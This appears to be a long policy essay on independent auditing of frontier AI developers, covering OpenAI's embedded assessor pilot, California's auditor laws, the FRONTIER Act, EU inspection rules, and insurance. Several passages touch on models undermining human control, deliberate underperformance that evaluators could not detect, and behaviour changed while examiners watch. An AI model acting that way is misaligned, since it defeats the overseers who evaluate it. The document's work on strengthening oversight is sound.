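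### Altman's promise of employee-like access

Many critics say these terms break Altman's September promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She thinks interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

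The critics have interests too. Korbak is in a dispute with the company that fired him, and Nightingale is an outside group that would benefit from wider access. Mother Jones, which published one of the harshest assessments, disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright violations.

Transluce wrote that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". This is the most convincing evidence that access was limited, because Transluce took part and would have looked better if it could have claimed otherwise. In October, METR had proposed that evaluators should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than the one METR had proposed.

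OpenAI replied to NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the four relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. No law or generally accepted standard defines embedded evaluation, but the AI Evaluator Forum had already published minimum conditions for outside evaluations, and GovAI had described what embedded assessors should be able to do. Even without a standard, having to ask falls short of Altman's own term, "employee-like", because employees can usually talk to colleagues without permission.

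The claim that access will deepen is more plausible. Over the summer, METR and Redwood could not disclose OpenAI's redactions on their own, whereas Apollo and Transluce can now describe how redactions affect their conclusions. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to do a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is doing this at all, and with credible partners, but thinks it does not fulfil Altman's promise. He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and did not mention the promise.

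A company's first agreement with new assessors usually has tighter limits than later ones, and the leaks OpenAI fears would be hard to undo. The next agreements should be judged by whether they drop the limits that have little to do with leaks. Protecting a secret design may require redactions, but it doesn't obviously require a ban on publishing any result about an internal model.

### The right to describe one's limits

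Apollo and Transluce both stress that they can tell the public how OpenAI restricted their work. Transluce will report what access it requested, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo will name the questions it could not assess. Apollo calls this right to disclose restrictions "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the pilot.

If Apollo reports that it found no attempt by a model to undermine human control, the right should at least let readers distinguish areas where Apollo looked and found nothing from areas where OpenAI would not let it look. Under New York's hiring law, by contrast, the public could not tell whether an employer had no audit to publish or was hiding one. The right also gives OpenAI a reason to refuse less, because a long list of refusals would be embarrassing.

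Readers learn less from a refusal if OpenAI also refuses often when nothing is wrong. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a training run has a serious problem, and that OpenAI would refuse to show the records 60% of the time if there were one. If OpenAI would also refuse 30% of the time when there is no problem, to protect trade secrets or security, a reported refusal raises the reader's estimate to 33%. If it would refuse only 5% of the time when there is no problem, the estimate rises to 75%. Broader permitted reasons for refusing make it harder to distinguish a suspicious refusal from an ordinary one.

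OpenAI's permitted reasons for withholding data are broad. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists technical infeasibility, security risks and the protection of intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable, but Apollo may not be able to tell if it breaks that promise. Even if OpenAI always keeps it, readers can't infer from a refusal whether there is a problem.

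An assessor's list of refusals is also limited to what it knew to request. Like the academics in Meta's election studies, an assessor who cannot read Slack and meets only approved employees may not know what to ask for. Its list could be honest and still omit the most important records, so the list's value depends heavily on the assessor's access to people.

Using the right may also hurt Transluce in its negotiations with OpenAI. Transluce will finish its six weeks in January, shortly before the two settle the terms of the larger assessment. It will need OpenAI's goodwill just when a blunt account of the company's refusals would be most useful to the public. Agreeing on access for the larger assessment before the first report comes out would remove much of the pressure to hold back.

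Apollo has been willing to speak up so far. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reported Apollo as saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps so much that Apollo could not determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Apollo may have been referring to the limits it accepted in November rather than to a later cut. Researchers at Nightingale also thought the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Readers now know that an inconclusive report may result from the terms and should not be taken as reassurance, but they would still not know whether the models are safe.

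In Transluce's case, the Safety and Security Committee will have both the full findings and the published report, so it could state publicly whether the published version gives a fair picture, without revealing what OpenAI removed. Its members would have to be willing to contradict the company they oversee, but they would not need OpenAI to invite them back.

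## Laws on who may audit an AI company

OpenAI could pick its four assessors and limit their work because no American law specified which assessors it had to admit or on what terms. During 2026, California and the European Union adopted rules on who may examine an AI company, members of Congress introduced a bill, and six companies signed a one-page promise at the White House. The European Commission can choose the examiner itself. The American laws and proposals mostly leave the choice to the company, though California's advisers want the state to consider making that choice instead.

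### California registers auditors but requires no audits

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state. SB 813 lets some of them apply for a higher rank as an independent verification organization (IVO), a body the state recognises as expert in assessing AI's risks. Neither law requires AI companies to be audited.

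From January 2029, anyone who wants to offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California must first register with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to the legal site Mondaq. A covered audit checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. California already requires the largest developers to publish and implement a safety framework, so an audit of whether a company follows its framework would probably count. A research group that tests a model out of scientific interest probably would not need to register.

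AB 1405 restricts auditors' ties in three ways. An auditor must refuse the work if it has a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It may not evaluate its own earlier work. It also may not assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the past 12 months. If the head of monitoring at OpenAI left to join an audit firm, she could not audit that monitoring for a year, but the firm could send one of her colleagues. The 12-month rule does not cover the opposite move, so an auditor could join a company soon after approving its controls. (A job offer during the audit would probably count as an impairing interest.)

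The audit fee evidently does not count as one, nor does it under New York City's hiring law. The text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) explicitly allows an IVO to accept payment from the company at market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. This rules out the most direct financial pressure, but the auditor may still hope for repeat business. Suppose an audit costs $1 million a year, and a harsh report lowers the chance that the company renews the contract from 90% to 50%. A mild report is then worth $400,000 more in expected revenue to the auditor than a harsh one, even though the contract never ties payment to the result.

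Companies can also support an evaluator without paying a fee. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI for running its models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The model used to help with the analysis also came from the same family as one involved in the attack. Under SB 813, the agency must consider whether an IVO keeps financial relationships from affecting its judgement. The agency will have to decide whether free credits are such a relationship. The law gave it until January 2028 to do so, but Newsom has since moved the deadline up to May 2027.

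An audit report under AB 1405 must describe the audit's scope, results and limits, what the company should fix, and whether the company followed its own internal safety standards. The auditor must keep the report for ten years, but the law does not appear to give the public access to it. Under SB 813, each IVO must report to the state every year on its methods and on any changes in its funding or governance that affect its independence, but it need not include its findings about any company.

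The state can remove a dishonest auditor from the register or refer it to the attorney general, and SB 813 requires a procedure for ending an IVO's designation. Members of the public will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, but New York's experience with complaints suggests this will work only if someone outside the company knows enough to complain.

Companies have one legal reason to buy an audit anyway. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit was performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. An earlier version of SB 813 would have shielded companies from such lawsuits. Mondaq suggests that courts may now treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but calls the clause's exact meaning unclear. The clause doesn't mention the audit's result. A company might therefore seek credit for an audit that found serious faults, while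 the injured person used the same audit to show that the company knew about them. Companies have a reason to buy a cheap audit if courts reward them merely for having had one, and to look for a lenient auditor if courts also consider the findings.

### What California's advisers recommended in November

On 18 September, Newsom, who had vetoed an AI safety bill two years earlier, ordered state agencies to consult national experts on tougher measures, such as placing IVOs inside the companies. The resulting 85-page plan came out two months later and is meant to ensure that audits assess risks accurately and are not just "regulatory theater", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026).

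Under the plan, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require them to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would license the IVOs and revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise. The state should also consider assigning auditors to companies, as the researchers did in Gujarat, which would stop a company from punishing a strict auditor by hiring another.

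Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. Since METR takes no fee, that pressure must come largely from its need for access. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who backed AB 1405, quotes other evaluators as saying that they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in". Having the state assign auditors would reduce this pressure only if the law also required companies to admit them.

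One of the recommendations might work against the others. The advisers want a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, to fund CalCompute, a public computing service. With a 10% surcharge, for example, a $2 million audit would cost $2.2 million, so a company would have a slightly stronger reason to buy a smaller audit. A company whose evaluator charged nothing would pay no surcharge. A levy on companies' revenue or computing would raise money without making audits more expensive.

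The people behind the plan had interests of their own and little reason to ask whether California needed IVOs at all. The Government Operations Agency, which developed the plan, already runs the IVO scheme that it would enlarge. One of the four outside experts, the Johns Hopkins professor Gillian Hadfield, helped invent the theory behind IVOs. Newsom is widely expected to run for president. These interests don't make the advice wrong, and Hadfield's knowledge is an obvious reason to consult her.

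The plan is not yet law. Legislators could propose bills from 7 December, under a new governor, Xavier Becerra. He has promised to act quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", but CalMatters quotes no similar promise from him about audits.

### The FRONTIER Act and the White House Accord

Members of both parties in Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to the AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, republished by the Institute for Law and AI, the act would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs, which would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. The developers would typically choose and pay the IVOs, but because the findings would go to an official, a company could not simply withhold a bad report, the way employers can under New York City's hiring law.

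Supporters of IVOs disagree somewhat about what an IVO should examine. A writer from Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, argues in the Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that verification is "an independent crash test" of the product, rather than a check on "whether a lab lived up to its word". This differs from auditing a company's risk management, and the lack of agreed tests that would hamper back-checks of AI models would hamper it too.

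Some states have started making their own rules. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to have a yearly audit from 2028. Connecticut will run a multi-year pilot in which its consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). A certificate from an IVO will help a company in court but won't fully protect it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, has no legal force. The National Law Review describes its four layers. A company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. The company partners with an outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls, and an independent committee of its board oversees both sets of reports and makes sure managers fix the problems.

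The accord does not say who qualifies as independent, how the auditor should test, or whether anyone outside the company should see the results. Anthropic would break its promise if it dismissed METR and hired nobody else, but not if it replaced METR with a more lenient evaluator. The board committee is the most useful part, because a manager who wants to release a model on time cannot easily keep a bad finding from the directors. The companies also accepted the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which critics can quote if the companies later oppose such a law.

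### How the European Commission can examine a model

Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign should bring in outside evaluators in some circumstances. Each company finds its own evaluator and is exempt if it searches early but finds nobody qualified.

The Commission can also examine a model itself under Article 92 of the AI Act. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, it can do so when it lacks the information to judge whether a company complies, or when it wants to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU, especially after an alert from its panel of scientists. These are inspections in particular cases and do not replace regular audits.

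The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, sets the rules for such inspections. The Commission can demand access to source code, the systems that run a model, and the model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. It can ask for every level of access that the company's employees have, and it can make the company switch off any logging that would show what the examiners did. A company that refuses access risks a fine. OpenAI's assessors, by contrast, have to ask for more access and can only report a refusal.

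In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) explains why access to a model's internals matters. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025, it had no access to the model's internal reasoning, so it could not have detected deliberate underperformance. Uuk adds that a company that could watch the examiners might adapt the model's behaviour to their tests.

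The Commission appoints the outside experts, normally from those who answer an open call. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company and whether the two had a contract in at least the past 12 months. The company can object to an expert but cannot veto one. The Next Web reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, but that figure counts individuals, so it doesn't show how many teams could test a large model.

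Uuk, who leads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, found the draft of these rules too weak because it did not make experts declare their interests, and it mentioned contracts but not research grants, free computing or seats on advisory boards. The EU's medicines agency checks experts' employment in industry over the past three years, and its food safety agency asks experts to declare their interests from the past five. The adopted version requires a declaration and lets the Commission dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt. It still sets no waiting period before an expert can take a job at an AI company after an evaluation. Uuk wanted one of 12 months.

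He also proposed being more lenient about past jobs at first, letting people coming straight from AI companies serve as evaluators until August 2028 because so few others have the skills. This reverses the emphasis of California's 12-month rule. If most of the qualified people work at five or six companies, a strict rule about past jobs could leave the Commission with evaluators who are independent but miss problems. A rule about future jobs would do less harm because it would exclude nobody at appointment, though it might discourage some people from applying.

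The Commission has a stake as well, because it proposed the AI Act and enforces it. The regulation protects companies against a biased examination by giving them access to the documents behind preliminary findings and at least 21 days to answer, but it gives the public no such protection. Uuk complained that the draft did not require the Commission to publish even a summary of what it found, and the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* does not list publication among its topics either. If the Commission found a serious fault in a popular model and settled the matter quietly, outsiders might never learn of it.

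| | Is an audit required? | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Which ties matter? | Who gets the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1405 | No | The company | The company | Interests that impair objectivity; responsibility for the subject in the past 12 months | The company |
| California, SB 813 | No | The company | The company, but not by result | Dependence on the company or control by it | The company; the state learns about the IVO's methods and funding |
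| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Yes, for the largest developers | The company, from licensed IVOs | The company | Left to licensing | Federal overseers |
| White House Accord | Promised, not required | The company | Not stated | Not stated | A committee of the company's board |
| EU, Article 92 | When the Commission decides | The Commission | Presumably the Commission | Shared owners, staff or resources; contracts in at least the past 12 months | The Commission |

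### The case for competing private verifiers

IVOs are based on an idea called a regulatory market, in which the government sets the level of safety it wants and licenses private organisations to make sure that companies reach it. Companies choose among the licensed organisations. Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic described the idea in 2023, and Fathom, whose chief executive is Andrew Freedman, turned a similar idea into model legislation. Hadfield's version requires every developer to have a licensed organisation, while Fathom's is voluntary and gives developers that join some protection from lawsuits.

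The argument starts from the premise that officials understand advanced models less well than the companies that build them, and that a technical rule may be out of date before it takes effect. This is largely true, though governments can hire experts, as the EU has done and as Britain did for its AI Security Institute. Rules also don't have to be technical. California's advisers want companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and new models would not make that rule outdated.

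Supporters assume that a government can state the outcome it wants and check whether it has achieved it. It can do this for common harms by counting them, but counting hardly helps with catastrophes because they are so rare. Suppose the government tolerates a risk of one catastrophe per developer in 1,000 years, and five developers operate for 20 years. If the real risk is ten times the tolerated level, there is still about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that no catastrophe happens in that time. The government would have to judge the verifiers by something else, such as the quality of their tests, which requires the technical knowledge it was supposed not to need.

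Competition among verifiers is meant to make testing improve along with the models, because a verifier that finds a faster or more reliable test should win clients. This is the most attractive part of the theory, but it depends on what the clients want. A company that fears an expensive accident will want a verifier that finds faults, while one that mainly wants to release its product next month will want a certificate.

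Freedman also argues that having private experts measure the risks and politicians decide what to do about them would "insulate the facts" from politics. Scholl replies that even the settled facts about vaccines have not been protected from politics at all. AI testing seems even more exposed to politics, since its facts are less settled and a finding can delay a product worth billions. Still, an official would probably find it harder to suppress a finding if several private verifiers did the testing instead of a single agency.

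Clark's proposal would regulate his own employer, among others. The company would have to pay for oversight but could choose its overseer, and many companies would prefer that to having a government inspector.

### Can the threat of losing a licence keep verifiers strict?

Scholl's main objection is that verifiers would offer the minimum that the government accepts and compete on speed and price, as rating agencies did with mortgage securities before 2008. A company's customers might not object to weak verification. People who buy a building want strict fire inspections because they might be inside when it burns, but many buyers of AI would bear little of the damage from a catastrophe, so they may see light oversight as a sign that the company concentrates on useful features.

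The government can take away a lenient verifier's licence, but this deters leniency only if the government catches it often enough. Suppose leniency brings a verifier $5 million a year in extra fees, and its licence is worth $50 million. The verifier has a financial reason to be strict only if its yearly chance of being caught exceeds 10%. If the government notices leniency only after a disaster, and disasters are rare, the chance will be far lower. Governments certified the rating agencies too. As Scholl points out, an agency that refused to inflate its ratings would have lost business immediately, while any punishment for inflating them was about a decade away.

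A government could raise the chance by repeating some of the tests, as Gujarat's back-checkers did. It would also have to be willing to use the penalty. If Connecticut approves five IVOs and withdraws one licence, it loses a fifth of its verifiers, and that IVO's clients may have to wait for a certificate. Governments have faced this difficulty with the four big accounting firms. Smaller penalties are easier to use, so a law should include fines and temporary limits on taking new clients.

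A verifier also needs penalties less drastic than dropping the client. Hadfield and Clark's version would let it impose meaningful penalties on a developer, but in Fathom's version, Scholl writes, it could only drop the client and lose the income. A verifier that found a moderate problem might well ignore it rather than lose the contract.

Assigning verifiers at random would stop companies from choosing a lenient one. Scholl thinks this would destroy the advantage of a market, since a verifier that gets its clients at random gains nothing from a better test. But verifiers could still compete if the state gave more assignments, or higher fees, to those whose findings held up best when somebody repeated their tests. Gujarat paid auditors for accuracy in this way. California's advisers, who include Hadfield, appear open to assignment, so at least one founder of the theory may not think companies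 need to choose their own verifiers.

Even a strict verifier may change less than the law's supporters hope. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess themselves only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to persuade them to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements prevent tests that are only for show. Both could be right, since a law can force careless companies to act but also give careful ones a reason to do only the minimum.

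### Making insurers do the inspecting

The AI Frontiers essay proposes that the law require developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would pay when a developer is held liable for harm, so it would lose money if it misjudged the danger.

Suppose an insurer sells a policy that covers up to $1 billion. It puts the chance of a full claim at 1% a year, so it charges $10 million a year. If the real chance is 3%, it will lose an average of $20 million a year. It should therefore be willing to spend $2 million on an inspection that reveals the mistake, whereas an auditor that missed the same danger would still be paid.

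An insurer may also pay for safety measures that no single company would. The Institute for Law and AI compares this to fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door, but its owner ignores that benefit when deciding what to spend. An insurer that covers the whole street gains from the added protection. Similarly, an insurer with several AI companies as clients could pay for a better method of detecting stolen models and share it with all of them.

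An insurer has no financial interest in preventing damage beyond the limit of its cover. If the worst accident would cause $100 billion of damage, an insurer that pays at most $1 billion bears 1% of it. If a $2 million inspection would cut the yearly chance of that accident by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save society $100 million a year on average but save the insurer only $1 million, so the insurer would not pay for it. Insurance therefore gives the weakest incentive to prevent the accidents that safety frameworks mostly address. It also covers only what a court would make the developer pay, which may exclude some kinds of harm.

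AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests raising the limit with catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money that a separate legal entity holds in safe assets, and the developer pays them for taking the risk. If a defined disaster happens, the investors lose their money. Because the money is already set aside, payment does not depend on an insurer surviving the disaster. The government could make such cover a condition of a developer's licence, much as it requires cover for nuclear plants and offshore drilling. But an investor with a small share of a bond would be unlikely to inspect an AI company and would rely on someone else's estimate of the risk. If the developer chose and paid for that estimate, the bond would have the same problem as a company-paid audit.

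Insurers also have almost no past catastrophes from which to calculate a price. If ten developers operated for five years without one, the annual risk per developer could still be anywhere from zero to about 6%, at 95% confidence. The fair price for $1 billion of cover could then be anywhere from nothing to roughly $60 million a year.

AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have already asked for government permission to limit what they pay for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Another insurer, Mosaic, said people see the technology as too much of a "black box". If the law required cover that nobody would sell, developers would have to stop work or the government would have to insure them. A government insurer could still inspect developers, but it would be spending taxpayers' money rather than its own.

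Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, and it is not encouraging. The Washington think tank CSIS says in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. Insurers priced the risk without doing much to reduce it. CSIS considers the lack of information the most basic failure in AI insurance too, because insurers cannot see whether customers have the controls they describe.

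An insurer would therefore still need somebody to examine the company. Under compulsory insurance, the insurer would hire that person, which is an advantage because the insurer wants to know the truth. But insurers also compete for customers, and one that skips the inspection can offer a lower price and may earn good profits for years before a large claim arrives. Compulsory insurance may work best for medium-sized harms that happen often enough for insurers to learn from them, with a public regulator responsible for catastrophes.

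### How much should an audit let people conclude?

None of the American laws and proposals specifies how deep an audit must go. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, the auditor relies mostly on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, the auditor accepts fewer claims without checking them and examines the whole organisation, including its security, its decisions and the models it uses only internally.

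AAL-1 matches current best practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all developers of advanced AI. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, which requires auditors to see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

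The scale would make audit findings harder to misuse. "We found no serious problem" means much more at AAL-4 than at AAL-1, where the company may have selected the evidence. A company that advertised a clean audit would have to state the level, and legislators could require a higher level for a model that can attack computer systems than for a chatbot. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when the facts behind them change, since an audit may be misleading within weeks if the company updates the model. A yearly audit like the one Illinois requires could be out of date for most of the year.

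Their safeguards for independence go further than California's laws:

- Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. SB 813 requires something similar of IVOs, but only to the state.
- People would have to wait before moving from a company to an auditor or from an auditor to a company. AB 1405 sets a waiting period only for the first of these moves.
- Standard contracts would keep companies from shopping for favourable auditors. California's laws do not require them.
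- Policymakers would look urgently for ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, for which a common fund is one candidate.

They also propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the oversight board that inspects American accounting firms. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The threat of losing a licence depends on lenient auditors being caught, which this body would make more likely. It would still be exposed to politics, as the recent changes at the accounting board show.

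Many of the 48 authors would gain from a law that followed their advice. They include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Fathom. Two work for the AI Underwriting Company, and one of these, Rajiv Dattani, is also on METR's board. Auditors who ask for waiting periods and disclosure are asking for limits on themselves, which counts in their favour. But they are less likely to ask whether a government inspector would do the job better, and their plan assumes a large private auditing profession.

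### Do the laws provide for a study of their own effects?

Audits of AI companies, like New York's bias audits, cannot show whether the law governing them made anyone safer. That requires a separate study of the law's effects, which few of these laws provide for.

SB 813 requires the agency to report to the legislature what its working groups on standards concluded, and each IVO to report its methods and funding. The working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Neither report has to show whether audited companies had fewer accidents. AB 1405 mainly regulates auditors' conduct, and the White House Accord sets out no review of its results. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal overseers would receive reports on how developers manage risk, which would be useful evidence but would not estimate the Act's effects.

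Article 112 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate the Act periodically and report to the European Parliament and the member states' governments. The Commission will therefore partly be judging its own work. It can hire outside researchers, as it did for the CEPS cost study, but it would still choose and pay them. Parliament could reduce this problem by appointing the researchers itself and giving them a right to the Commission's data.

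Even a researcher with no stake in the answer would find it hard to measure the effect of audits in California. Audits are voluntary, so the companies that buy them will probably be the more careful ones. If audited companies had half as many incidents as the others, that might have been true before the audits too. The stricter reporting rules that the advisers want would also increase the number of reports, even if the number of incidents stayed the same. A researcher would need figures from before the change, counted in the same way. California could start collecting them now, because its register does not become compulsory until 2029.

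If California starts assigning auditors, it could test at little extra cost whether they report more faults than auditors chosen by the companies. It could draw lots to decide which companies get an assigned auditor in the first year and which in the second, then have someone else repeat a sample of the tests in both groups. Each audit contains many separate findings to compare, but there are too few leading developers for the trial to show whether catastrophes become less likely. The agency that runs the register should leave the comparison to an outsider, such as a state auditor like New York's Comptroller.
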